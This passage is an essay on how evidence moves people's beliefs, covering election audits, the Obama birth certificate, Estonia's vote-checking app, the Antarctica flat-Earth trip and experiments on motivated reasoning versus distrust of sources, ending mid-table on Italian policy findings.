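| Barack Obama's birth certificate, 2011 | Polls of the public before and after its release | No |
| Results of American election audits | People who saw different information at random | Yes |
| Florida's audit reports and ballot images | People who saw a report, the images or neither | Yes |
| The number of ballots an audit examines | The same people before and after learning it | No |
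| Estonians' own online votes | Voters who knew of or used a checking app and voters who did not | No, voters sorted themselves |
| The midnight sun in Antarctica, 2024 | What a few witnesses and their followers said | No |

### Obama's birth certificate

Obama was born in Hawaii, but during his 2008 campaign a rumour spread that he had been born in Kenya and so could not legally be president. His campaign published a computer copy of his birth certificate, and in 2009 the director of Hawaii's health department confirmed that he was born there. The rumour continued, and Donald Trump and other Republicans criticised Obama for withholding the longer original document. He released it on 27 April 2011.

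YouGov asked Americans whether the statement "Barack Obama was born in the United States" was true, in the days before the release and again just after it. It repeated the question twice in 2012.

| Answer (%) | Before release | Just after | January 2012 | July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: true | 55 | 67 | 59 | 55 |
| Everyone: false | 15 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| Everyone: not sure | 30 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
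| Republicans: true | 30 | 47 | 27 | 31 |
| Republicans: false | 25 | 23 | 37 | 33 |
| Republicans: not sure | 45 | 29 | 35 | 36 |

Two-thirds of the 12-point gain had disappeared by January, and YouGov (2012) found none of it left by July. Most of the initial gain came from people who had been unsure. The share of Republicans who answered "not sure" fell by 16 points, and the share who answered "false" fell by only two. These are net changes, so some people may have moved in the opposite direction.

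*Obama's Birth Certificate Convinces Some, but Not All, Skeptics* (Morales, 2011) reports a similar rise in Gallup's telephone polls. The share of Americans who thought Obama was "definitely" born in the country rose from 38 to 47 per cent. Among Republicans, the share who thought he definitely or probably was rose from 35 to 49 per cent, and the share who thought he was definitely or probably born elsewhere fell from 43 to 23 per cent. YouGov, by contrast, found almost no fall in outright denial. Gallup's wording may explain the difference, because someone who suspected that Obama was born abroad could choose "probably" in Gallup's poll but might have chosen "not sure" in YouGov's. If so, the certificate mostly persuaded people with weak suspicions.

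Neither YouGov nor Gallup had a comparison group that never saw the certificate. On 1 May, four days after the release, Obama announced that American forces had killed Osama bin Laden, which made Obama more popular. YouGov's second poll ran from 30 April to 3 May, and Gallup's began on 5 May. Brendan Nyhan, co-author of the 2010 backfire experiments, pointed to a *Washington Post* poll taken after the release but before the news about bin Laden (Nyhan, *Why did birther support drop so much?*). Belief in the rumour had halved since the *Post* last asked in April 2010, but other events in between could have contributed. Together, the polls make it very likely that the certificate changed people's answers, at least for a few weeks.

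Nyhan had doubted that releasing Obama's birth certificate would change people's beliefs. He offered several explanations for why it did: the document was unusually definitive, the news covered it everywhere, and no prominent conservative disputed that it was genuine. He contrasted the certificate with the 2004 official report that found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A birth certificate can establish where someone was born, but no search can fully establish that something does not exist, and nobody could prove that Iraq had not hidden the weapons or moved them to Syria. In 2006, half of Americans still told pollsters that Iraq had had them.

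Nyhan also suspected that some people had never really believed the rumour and had used the question to express disapproval of Obama. This could help to explain why the share of all respondents who denied that Obama was born in America rose from 15 per cent before the certificate's release to 20 per cent in July 2012. The rise is probably too large to be chance, and forgetting the certificate should only have returned people to their earlier answers. By July 2012 Obama was campaigning for re-election, and his opponents had more reason to give a hostile answer.

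Publishing the record also gave committed doubters something new to attack. They had said the computer copy was not the original, and when the original appeared, they searched the White House's PDF for signs of forgery. A certificate could prove little to people who thought that Obama or Hawaii's officials would forge one.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Most American states recheck some ballots by hand after an election. A traditional audit examines a fixed share, such as 1 per cent of precincts, however close the race was. A risk-limiting audit instead examines as many ballots as it takes to be confident that the right candidate won. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab (2023) describes the procedure, which Colorado adopted statewide in 2017:

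1. Officials account for the paper ballots, to make sure that they have the right number.
2. They draw a random sample. Some roll ten-sided dice in public to produce the random numbers.
3. People read the sampled ballots and compare them with the machine count.
4. If the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough, the audit stops. Otherwise they draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted every one by hand. The full hand count replaces the original result if the two differ.

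Officials choose the risk limit in advance. If they set it at 5 per cent and the reported winner really lost, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing to correct the result.

One common stopping rule limits the chance of confirming a wrong result to 5 per cent. Suppose the reported result is 60 per cent to 40. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for each sampled ballot for the reported winner, and by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for each ballot for the loser. They stop sampling and accept the reported result when the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If the election was a tie, each sampled ballot is equally likely to be for either candidate, so the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. The score then does not grow on average, and by a theorem in probability its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the reported winner lost, the chance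 is smaller.

If the reported result is right, the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 150 ballots on average. For a result of 52 to 48, it takes about 3,800 ballots. The margin is five times smaller, and in this type of audit the sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the sample is about 25 times larger. Auditors need fewer ballots if they can compare each one with the machine's reading of it.

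The number of ballots an audit needs to check hardly depends on the total number of votes. In Denver in 2020, an audit with a 4 per cent risk limit needed to check 523 of about 394,000 ballots. For Kenya's 2017 presidential election, with 15.6 million votes, an audit with a 1 per cent risk limit would have needed to check 166 ballots in the best case, according to Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*.

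A risk limit translates easily into a likelihood ratio. An audit always ends by confirming a correct result, but it confirms a wrong one with a probability of at most 0.05. The ratio is therefore at least 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Take a voter who thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the declared winner really won. That is odds of 0.43, which a confirming audit should raise to 8.6, or 90 per cent. But if the voter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the auditors would confirm any result, the ratio falls to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 1.9, and the voter should end up at 45 per cent. (The voter's beliefs are invented.)

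These audits also take the paper ballots as given, so they cannot rule out that ineligible people voted or that someone swapped ballots before the audit. Many of the allegations about the 2020 presidential election were of this kind.

### What voters make of an audit

*Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compiled the results of audits from that election. Many Republicans still thought that Joe Biden had not legitimately won, but their reasons changed. Another paper from the MIT Election Data and Science Lab cites polls in which the share of Republicans who said they had "solid evidence" for this view fell from 54 to 33 per cent, while the share who said they had "suspicion only" rose from 15 to 30 per cent.

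With the two groups combined, the share of Republicans who held the view fell only from 69 to 63 per cent. Many people seem to have stopped claiming to have evidence but kept the conclusion. These polls cannot show what caused the change, because there was no control group and audits were only part of the information that came out in those years, alongside court rulings and news reports.

Verified Voting (2025), an organisation that campaigns for risk-limiting audits, reports that after learning about these audits, 61 per cent of voters want them in their state and 14 per cent do not. But people can want audits without believing their results. In 2023, the MIT lab's review of election auditing found no consistent evidence that audits raise or lower public confidence in results.

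In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, a working draft, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) told 2,000 Americans that a Democrat had won a presidential election. One group heard nothing else. A second also heard that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. The other two heard this too, and were told that the audit had found a difference in the total vote, of 0.02 per cent for one group and 1 per cent for the other.

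| Information about the audit | Change in confidence that the right candidate won |
|---|---|
| Outcome unchanged | +0.005 (may be zero) |
| Outcome unchanged, 0.02% difference | +0.060 |
| Outcome unchanged, 1% difference | +0.055 |

The standard errors imply that the two larger effects are about 0.15 standard deviations. None of the three messages had a statistically significant effect on confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. Only two of the nine comparisons were significant, both just past the usual threshold, so the evidence that exact counts help is weak. Simply mentioning an audit could have an effect as large as 0.06, so the experiment does not prove that doing so is useless.

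Surprisingly, a 1 per cent difference did no harm, although it would amount to roughly 1.5 million votes in a presidential election. Participants' expectations may explain this. Only a third of them thought that election workers and machines miscount fewer than 1 per cent of ballots, and most Republicans thought the figure was above 5 per cent. An audit that finds 1 per cent of ballots wrong would reassure someone who expected 5 per cent.

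Jaffe and colleagues also showed each participant three pairs of imaginary counties and asked which county's result they trusted more. Every county had held an audit, and the details of the audits varied at random. Publishing the audit's results had the largest effect. Participants preferred counties that posted the results for everyone, and were most wary of counties that kept them secret. They also preferred audits of 10 per cent of ballots to audits of 1 per cent. The number of errors (0, 10 or 100 ballots) made no consistent difference.

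Overall, participants also preferred an outside contractor to local or state officials. Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues trace this difference to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders to review the 2020 result and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. When participants rated each county's result separately, the preferences for public results and larger samples held up, but the researchers do not say that the preference for contractors did.

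These choices show which audit people find more reassuring, not how much any audit reassures them. Participants also trusted results more when their own party had won, so confidence can change without new evidence about the count. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters’ Confidence in Elections* reports that confidence shifted after the 2024 presidential election, partly because influential officials stopped casting doubt on elections.

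A revised version of Jaffe and colleagues' *Trust in the Count* is due to appear in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, according to co-author Loffredo's website. Its abstract says the findings reinforce the expectation that audits increase trust, whereas the 2023 draft described the positive effect of a confirming audit as very weak.

A larger experiment had clearer results. In the days before the 2024 election, researchers working with The Elections Group showed more than 6,000 Americans a graphic about either a real audit in one jurisdiction or recycling. Every version of the audit graphic increased the share of people who were confident in that jurisdiction's elections. A step-by-step explanation of the process increased it the most, and a summary of the results increased it the least. The Elections Group has an interest in the graphics' success because it offers them to election officials as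 templates, but the recycling graphic is a good control.

The gain did not extend to elections in participants' own area, their state or the country. The Arizona fact-check similarly did not improve confidence in American elections. Someone who doubts a national result would need to hear about audits in many places, and each graphic covers only one.

### When a sound audit looks weak

Dalela and colleagues suspected that the small samples used in risk-limiting audits would put people off. In March 2021 they told 105 Americans about an imaginary election with about 3 million votes, in which officials planned to check a sample of ballots whose size would depend on the margin. Seventy per cent thought this would strengthen their confidence in the result. The researchers then gave the sample size, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 ballots, and said that it had left the auditors 99 per cent certain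 of the outcome. Only 44 per cent now thought the audit would strengthen their confidence, and 45 per cent thought it would not, up from 17 per cent.

Most participants wanted far more ballots, with a median preference of 6.9 per cent of all votes, or about 200,000 ballots. Of the 83 people who gave a usable figure, 12 wanted a full recount. Support fell from 87 to 39 per cent among Republicans and from 66 to 50 per cent among Democrats, though only 23 participants were Republicans.

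Everyone answered the question twice and learned the number in between, so there was no control group. Some people may have changed their answer simply because the researchers asked again. But nearly all those with a negative opinion said the sample was too small, so the number is the most likely cause. The description may also have sounded implausible. A 1 per cent risk limit means that if the outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 1 per cent chance of failing to correct it, which is different from the auditors being 99 per cent certain of the outcome.

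Dalela and colleagues suggest auditing more ballots than the statistics require and explaining the method better. The preference for 10 per cent samples in the experiment by Jaffe and colleagues supports auditing more ballots. But larger samples would take officials a lot of work and add little statistical evidence, since 150 randomly chosen ballots can be enough in a race with a wide margin.

### Letting people see the ballots

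Since 2022, researchers at Florida State University have run a website with audit results and images of real ballots from Leon County, Florida, so that people need not rely on a summary. The ballots are processed to protect voters' privacy. In *Election Transparency* (Case, Atkeson and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation, they tested the website on people who had voted in Florida in 2024, recruiting 1,088 through YouGov and 1,351 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. One group saw an audit report from their own county, another saw the Leon County website, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then rated their confidence in elections in Leon County, their own county, Florida and the country.

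Case and colleagues conclude that seeing audit results can increase confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive websites show promise. The findings are preliminary and come from the team that built the website. The control group went straight to the questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the ballots from that of any well-made official page. Showing the control group the Elections Group's graphic about recycling would have dealt with that problem better.

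Ballot images let anyone repeat the count, though very few people will. Voters cannot use them to confirm that officials included their own ballots, because secrecy requires that nobody can link a ballot to a name.

### Estonia's vote-checking app

Estonians who vote online can check their own vote. The country has allowed internet voting since 2005, and in the October 2025 local elections voters cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, according to the official election website, Valimised.ee (2025).

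In 2013 the state added a way to detect malicious software on a voter's computer that might send in a vote for a different candidate. The voting program encrypts the vote, the voter signs it with an electronic identity card or phone, and the computer displays a square barcode containing the random number used in the encryption. The voter has 30 minutes to scan the barcode with a phone app. The app downloads the encrypted vote from the election server, finds the candidate whose name gives the same result when encrypted with that random number, and displays the name. An attacker would have to control both the computer and the phone to hide a changed vote.

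Few online voters in Estonia check their votes. Between 2013 and 2019, voters checked 3 to 5 per cent of online votes. In the 2024 European Parliament election, nearly 10 per cent of online voters checked theirs, a record high according to RIA (2025), the state agency that runs the system.

In a chapter of *Electronic Voting* (Krimmer, Volkamer and colleagues, 2020), the Estonian political scientist Mihkel Solvak studied how the app relates to confidence, using surveys with about 6,000 interviews after six elections. Among online voters who knew about the app, 67.8 per cent were very confident that the system had correctly taken their vote into account, compared with 49.6 per cent of those who did not. The gap was still about 17 points after he controlled for age, sex, income, education and computer skills.

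Among people who knew about the app, having used it added about 8 points. The effect was just short of statistical significance, and its true size could be anywhere from about zero to 15 points. Knowing that a check exists may therefore matter more than carrying it out.

Voters who never check their votes can have good reason to be reassured by those who do. Suppose malicious software changes 100 votes at random and 5 per cent of voters check theirs. The chance that at least one of the 100 victims checks is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. But a victim who checks also has to notice the wrong name and report it. If only one in ten of them does, the chance of at least one report is 39 per cent. An attacker could also target people who seldom check. Solvak found that Linux users checked 21 per cent of their votes and Windows users 5 per cent, and that men were about twice as likely to check as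 women.

The surveys cannot show that the app caused the confidence, as Solvak acknowledges. People who already trust online voting may pay more attention to how it works. Knowing about the app was also associated with a 17-point increase in confidence that the system had correctly counted *other* people's votes, which the app does not check. That could be the reassurance just described, or people who know about the app could be more trusting in general.

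Solvak (2019) argues in *Online Elections* that trust comes before use. On average, nearly 70 per cent of Estonians trusted online voting between 2005 and 2019, and about 10 per cent were extremely sceptical. A more recent study, which Dueñas-Cid co-wrote and summarises in *What drives internet voting*, found that trust in the government and electoral institutions explained use of online voting much better than trust in the technology did.

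Many voters also misunderstand the check. For *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended Verifiability in the Estonian I-Vote Protocol* (2023), Hilt, Sein and colleagues interviewed 13 Estonians who had voted online. None said that the app exists to catch a computer that changes the vote. Several thought it was for catching their own mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong candidate. Asked what they would think if the app showed the wrong name, eight suspected a technical fault and eight said they would doubt themselves, with some giving both answers. People who blame themselves may not report a problem, and other voters' protection depends on those reports.

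After the interviewer explained the app's real purpose, eight participants said it made the voting system more trustworthy, and four said it made little difference. Earlier in the interview, four participants had said the check would not help people who already distrusted the government or the technology. One of them doubted that such a person would believe in scanning a barcode. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the country, and there was no comparison group, but the interviews suggest that the survey gap does not come from widespread understanding of the technology.

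### The midnight sun in Antarctica

Direct observation should avoid most of these problems, because the observer does not have to trust an official or a computer. Advocates of a flat Earth usually describe a disc with the North Pole at its centre, Antarctica as a wall of ice around the rim, and the sun circling overhead. On a tilted globe, the sun stays up all day near each pole in midsummer. On the disc, the sun would be on the opposite side from any given point on the rim for part of each day, so many advocates denied that Antarctica has a 24-hour sun.

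In December 2024 Will Duffy, a Colorado pastor who accepts that the Earth is round, took people from both sides of the flat-Earth dispute to Union Glacier in Antarctica. He called the trip the Final Experiment. The participants watched and filmed the sun circling the sky without setting.

Jeran Campanella, who ran a popular flat-Earth channel on YouTube, admitted on camera that he had been wrong about the 24-hour sun. He did not say that the Earth was a globe, and told his viewers to work out for themselves what the sun meant. Austin Whitsitt, another flat-Earth YouTuber on the trip, also accepted that the sun had not set, but said this was a single data point that did not refute a flat Earth.

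Whitsitt's position has some logic, since one observation can refute a particular map without refuting every possible flat Earth. How much he should have changed his mind depends on how unlikely a 24-hour sun in Antarctica would be if the Earth were flat. Advocates who called it impossible before the trip had in effect given it a probability near zero on a flat Earth, so seeing it should have nearly settled the matter for them. Deciding afterwards that some other flat map might allow it makes the observation much weaker evidence against a flat Earth. A written prediction before the trip, stating what each result would mean for the shape of the Earth as well as for the sun, would have made it harder to reinterpret the result this way.

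Campanella had predicted that people would call him a shill, and some did. Others said the group had faked the footage. Nobody surveyed followers before and after the trip, and there was no control group. People who write angry comments are probably among the most committed, so the comments can't show how many others quietly changed their minds.

For followers, the record was a video and the word of Campanella, an advocate they had trusted. Suppose a follower is 99 per cent sure that the Earth is flat and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that any advocate would lie for money. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the follower also believes that only a globe could produce a 24-hour sun in Antarctica. Campanella is then certain to report a 24-hour sun if the Earth is a globe, but would report one on a flat Earth only if someone had paid him. After his report, the follower should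 be 83 per cent sure that the Earth is flat and 84 per cent sure that Campanella has taken money. A follower who was only 90 per cent sure beforehand should drop to 31 per cent. The same video could therefore persuade many people with moderate doubts, while leading the most certain mainly to conclude that Campanella had taken money.

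## When people reject sound evidence, is the cause motivated reasoning or distrust?

A flat-Earth follower who decides that Campanella took money may be applying Bayes' rule correctly, given what he believed before the trip. Another may decide the same thing because he can't bear to have been wrong for ten years, and their comments under the video would look alike. The second follower is engaging in motivated reasoning, which many psychologists and political scientists have blamed for the failure of facts to change political opinions. The rival explanation is that people reject sound evidence because they distrust whoever presents or checks it.

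### Two causes of the same answer

Distrust of a source pulls the likelihood ratio of its evidence towards 1. Motivated reasoning instead adds something to Bayes' rule that does not belong there. In the model that Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, uses, it amounts to multiplying the odds by one more number, above 1 if the conclusion is welcome and below 1 if it is unwelcome:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor**

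In the earlier example of a risk-limiting audit, a voter's belief that the declared winner really won should have risen from 30 to 90 per cent, but distrust of the auditors held it at 45. Suppose another voter also starts at 30 per cent and trusts the auditors completely, but loathes the winner and has a motive factor of about 0.095. That voter also ends up at 45 per cent, so a pollster can't tell the two voters apart from their answers. The difference matters because a different auditor might persuade the first voter but wouldn't persuade the second.

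Differences in how Democrats and Republicans react to the same report don't settle the question either. Thaler points out that the two groups start with different beliefs and follow different media, so they can react differently without motivated reasoning.

### One police chase, several versions

Researchers can reduce the role of distrust by using a record that nobody disputes. In March 2001 police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for driving at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone. He fled, and after about seven minutes Officer Timothy Scott rammed his car from behind. The crash paralysed Harris from the neck down. He sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against him, eight to one. The majority thought film from the police cars showed so much danger to the public that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's account, and the Court put the film on its website. Justice Breyer had said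 at the hearing that he was on Harris's side until he watched the film. Justice Stevens watched it and thought it supported Harris.

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed about six minutes of the film to roughly 1,350 Americans. They first listed the facts both sides accepted, then asked people to judge the case as jurors would. About three-quarters agreed that the danger justified Scott's decision, and 74 per cent blamed Harris more than the police. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). "Hierarchs" scored above the middle of the sample on a scale of support for traditional social ranks, and "egalitarians" scored below it.

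| Viewers | Harris put the public at great risk of death | Danger justified Scott's decision |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.03 | 4.55 |
| Black | 4.42 | 3.51 |
| Republicans | 5.14 | 4.82 |
| Democrats | 4.85 | 4.07 |
| Hierarchs | 5.05 | 4.73 |
| Egalitarians | 4.90 | 4.14 |

Kahan and colleagues attribute these gaps to motivated reasoning, in which people decide disputed facts in ways that suit the groups they identify with. But the groups disagreed much less about the danger, which viewers could see in the film, than about whether it justified ramming the car. The gap between the parties was 0.29 points on the danger and 0.75 on the justification. People who agree about how dangerous the driving was can still disagree about whether stopping it justified risking the driver's life.

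Experience could also explain part of the gap. Kahan and colleagues expected Black viewers to side with Harris more often partly because they are more likely to have had bad encounters with the police, or to know people who have. Someone with that history might trust the film and still doubt that the police had to chase Harris. Researchers can't randomly assign people's histories or values, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from a wish to see one's own side vindicated.

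The divisions also look larger or smaller depending on how one describes them. Kahan and colleagues use a statistical model to predict that a rich, very conservative white man from Arizona would have an 88 per cent chance of thinking Harris much more at fault than the police, compared with 16 per cent for a liberal Black woman in Pennsylvania on a modest salary. These hypothetical jurors differ sharply on several characteristics at once. Among the real viewers, all the personal characteristics together accounted for only 4 to 14 per cent of the variation in answers, depending on the question, so most of the disagreement about this authentic film did not follow group lines.

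### Why the usual experiments can't decide

Most experiments on motivated reasoning randomise something, which should help identify the cause. In one common design, researchers describe the same study as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion and ask people how good the study is. In another, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile source. People tend to rate the welcome version higher, and because the rest of the text is identical, researchers have often concluded that motivated reasoning caused the difference.

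Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that such designs change more than the motive. In 2011, for example, Kahan and others reported that people were readier to call a scientist with excellent credentials an expert if he agreed with them about climate change. But someone who is already confident that the climate is warming has a reason to doubt a scientist who denies it, just as most of us would doubt a doctor who recommended smoking. Prior belief or an honest view about which sources are usually right could produce the whole pattern.

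In his 2023 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock challenges the motivated reasoning explanation more directly. He finds that the same information usually moves opposed groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. They remain far apart because they started far apart. If people mainly used evidence to defend their own side, the information should drive the groups further apart. In three earlier large survey experiments, Coppock and Andrew Guess looked for backlash against unwelcome information and found none.

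Parallel movement in two groups' beliefs rules out very strong motives but is consistent with mild ones. Suppose a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, and motivated reasoning multiplies that ratio by 1.2 in one group and 0.83 in the other. The first group multiplies its odds by 6 and the second by about 4.2, so both move towards the evidence and a survey would show two nearly parallel lines. The second group would move away from the evidence only if its motive factor were below 0.2.

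Defenders of motivated reasoning can therefore reply that Coppock has refuted a cruder theory than theirs. Kahan set out his version in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. He doubts that many people define themselves by an ideology, and treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups whose values they share. He asks whether people give evidence more or less weight depending on what those groups believe. A person could do this and still give unwelcome evidence some weight.

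Backlash does occur in special conditions. *The Fairest Test* describes experiments that gave each participant counterarguments on an issue they personally cared about. Mild counterarguments weakened people's attitudes and made them less certain, while abusive ones polarised them. However, people whose views harden after an insult may be reacting to the insult and not to the evidence.

### A test that leaves nothing to infer

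Thaler's design avoids the objection by Tappin and colleagues, because a fully rational participant would learn nothing from it. In June 2018 he recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, of whom 987 passed his attention checks. One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to answer with the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

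Each participant then read a message saying that the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News, and better estimates raised their chance of a $10 bonus. A Republican who guesses 60 has just said that higher and lower answers are equally likely, so neither "greater than 60" nor "less than 60" gives her any information about the source. She also knows nothing about either source that could make her distrust one message more than the other.

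If a participant rates the message "greater" as more trustworthy, it is probably because she would like violent crime to have risen under Obama. Participants did judge messages favouring their own party to be 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party (standard error 0.6). The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and wider among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The main results held in a new sample a year later.

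On the political topics, participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. People's guesses tend to err in the direction of their politics, so a true message usually corrects them in an unwelcome direction.

The weak point is the first guess, because if the Republican says 60 but privately thinks a higher number is more likely, trusting the word "greater" is rational. Thaler examined this possibility and found it unlikely to explain the results. His participants were mostly Democrats and all worked on Mechanical Turk, but he found no sizeable differences between demographic groups after allowing for party preference.

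If the average ratings lay about equally far above and below 50 per cent, Thaler's 9.1-point gap implies a motive factor of about 1.2 for welcome messages and 0.83 for unwelcome ones. With a factor of 0.83, the belief of the audit voter who loathes the winner would rise to 88 per cent instead of 90. Keeping that voter at 45 per cent would require a factor of 0.095. Motives as strong as those Thaler measured could not make someone dismiss a sound audit by a source they trust, though a person whose identity depends on the result may have stronger ones.

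Motives can also act earlier, by shaping whom people trust. Thaler's participants did this on a small scale when they trusted a source less because of its message. Suppose someone gives a newspaper a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, then reads ten unwelcome reports that reveal nothing about its reliability. If each report multiplies the odds by 0.83, trust falls to 14 per cent. Ten welcome reports would instead raise it to 86 per cent. The reader who now distrusts the paper might give the same survey answers as someone it had repeatedly misled.

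### A paid course on election fraud

Election fraud should be a hard test of the view that people follow the evidence. In September 2024, 28 per cent of Republicans told Gallup they were confident in the accuracy of that year's presidential vote, compared with 84 per cent of Democrats. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tested how far facts could change Republicans' views, in an experiment run from 1 to 4 November 2024, just before election day.

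The 871 participants, all self-described conservative Republicans, were randomly assigned to take a course on either election integrity or the three branches of government. The election course had about 24 short modules on subjects such as ballot tracking, non-citizen voting and Dominion voting machines. It rebutted false claims from both parties, including the claim that Donald Trump's campaign worked with Russia to alter vote counts in 2016. Participants could take notes, follow links to the evidence and ask an AI tutor questions.

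Participants earned $8.85 on average, with part of the payment depending on quizzes and a final test. They earned 10 cents for getting a module's quiz question right on the first attempt, and could not continue until they had chosen the correct answer. Nobody was paid for changing their mind, and the researchers made this clear. The group learning about government had the same kind of lessons, quizzes and payments.

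Both groups rated election integrity before and after, on scales that the researchers converted to a 0 to 100 range. The average rating began at 51 for American elections in general and 49 for the 2020 election. "Doubters" in the table are people who began below 50 on the relevant scale.

| Belief | Gain just after the course | Gain two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in general, everyone | 9.6 | 3.6 |
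| Elections in general, doubters | 14.7 | 4.5 |
| 2020 election, everyone | 10.9 | 3.4 |
| 2020 election, doubters | 15.2 | 5.1 |

Stagnaro and colleagues report the immediate gains across all participants as effect sizes of 0.64 and 0.71. These imply a spread of only about 15 points, probably what remains after adjusting for each person's first answer. The usual definition divides by the standard deviations of the first answers, 24.6 and 29.4 points, which gives smaller effects of 0.39 and 0.37. These are still large for a belief that many researchers thought facts could not change. Participants also became more confident in the coming 2024 election, which the course never discussed, but that result is less secure because it does not hold under the most pessimistic assumptions about people who dropped out.

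More people dropped out of the election course (22) than the other course (13). Even if every missing participant in the election group had given the lowest possible rating, and every missing participant in the other group the highest, there would still be gains of 5.6 and 6.6 points.

A more serious worry is that participants may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. Stagnaro and colleagues argue that any pressure to give those answers was the same in both groups, since both learned about institutions that work. I doubt it was quite the same, because only one group had just spent a long session reading that the fraud claims were false. The sample may also be unusually open-minded, as the researchers acknowledge, because they excluded people who said at the start that they did not want a lengthy study.

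After two weeks, about a third of the gain across all participants remained, or slightly more for elections in general. The effects of fact-checks that take a minute to read fade at a similar rate, so the course had a larger effect but apparently not a more lasting one. The true share remaining is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers assumed that the course had no lasting effect on the roughly one-fifth of participants who did not answer the second survey.

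Trump had also won the election in the meantime, and confidence rose slightly in the group that had learned about government. A national poll likewise found that Republicans had become more trusting of elections and Democrats less so. Once again, either motivated reasoning or distrust could explain the change. Each side may trust the count when it wins, but a Republican who believed that Democrats could rig a presidential election had also just seen them fail to do so.

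Two other results count against a strong form of motivated reasoning. Participants who knew more about politics changed their beliefs more, whereas the theory often predicts that knowledgeable people will resist most effectively because they are better at finding counterarguments. Participants also mostly trusted the course, rating it 5.6 out of 7 for trust and 2.6 out of 7 for bias. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that doubters had not been irrational before the course and may have given more weight to sources they trusted, such as Fox News or Trump.

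### Why shorter corrections did less

The course raised Republicans' general confidence in elections, while the Arizona fact-check and the fact-checks of Trump's claims that Bailard and colleagues tested did not. Stagnaro and colleagues also cite a large field experiment in which researchers mailed Californians information about the safeguards for postal votes. Turnout did not rise, though someone can believe that postal votes are safe and still not vote.

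The obvious difference is the dose, but short messages have sometimes worked with Republicans too. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* tested real public information videos by state and local officials after the November 2022 elections, and voters of all parties responded to them. The advance warnings that Carey, Fogarty and colleagues tested in the United States and Brazil were also short. In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the study, attributes their success to "novel facts about how elections are secured".

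Relevance may therefore matter more than length. The Arizona fact-check covered one county, while an account of how officials track ballots and check machines applies to every election that uses those methods. Length and relevance are linked to some extent, since a paragraph is too short to cover ballot tracking, non-citizen voting and voting machines. Outside experts told Scientific American that they admired the experiments on advance warnings but doubted the messages would work as well among voters surrounded by false claims from broadcasters and politicians. The same doubt applies to a course that people took because they were paid.

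Balance could have helped by making the course seem trustworthy. A partisan would have little reason to rebut their own party's claims as well as the other party's, so Republicans who saw the course reject Democratic claims about 2016 had grounds to think its makers were not simply campaigning. But nobody gave Republicans a version without the Democratic claims, so this is a guess.

The evidence on engagement is a little better. In the election group, people who scored higher on the final test changed their beliefs more, but the other group showed no such link. Learning the facts may have changed people's minds, or people who were willing to accept the facts may have found them easier to learn. An experiment that gave everyone the same modules but paid only some people for right answers would help separate these explanations.

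### Four Italian policies

The course came from researchers whom participants had no particular reason to dislike. In *Scientific Evidence and Belief Updating in Polarized Media Environments*, Bertoni, Falco and colleagues (2026) tested whether sound evidence is less persuasive when it comes from a politically hostile source. In May 2025 they asked 5,014 Italians, a sample designed to represent adults up to age 75, about the effects of four disputed policies. For each policy, some people answered straight away, while others first read a real finding that the researchers said had appeared in a left-leaning newspaper, a right-leaning one or various unnamed outlets.

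| What the evidence showed | Agreed without seeing it | Gain from seeing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Early retirement scheme reduced employment | 32.6% | +1.8 (may be zero) |
| Legal status reduced crime among immigrants | 17.5% | +11.2 |
| Weaker job protection raised employment | 14.9% | +5.3 |
| Minimum income did not make recipients with jobs work less | 43.3% | +7.8 |

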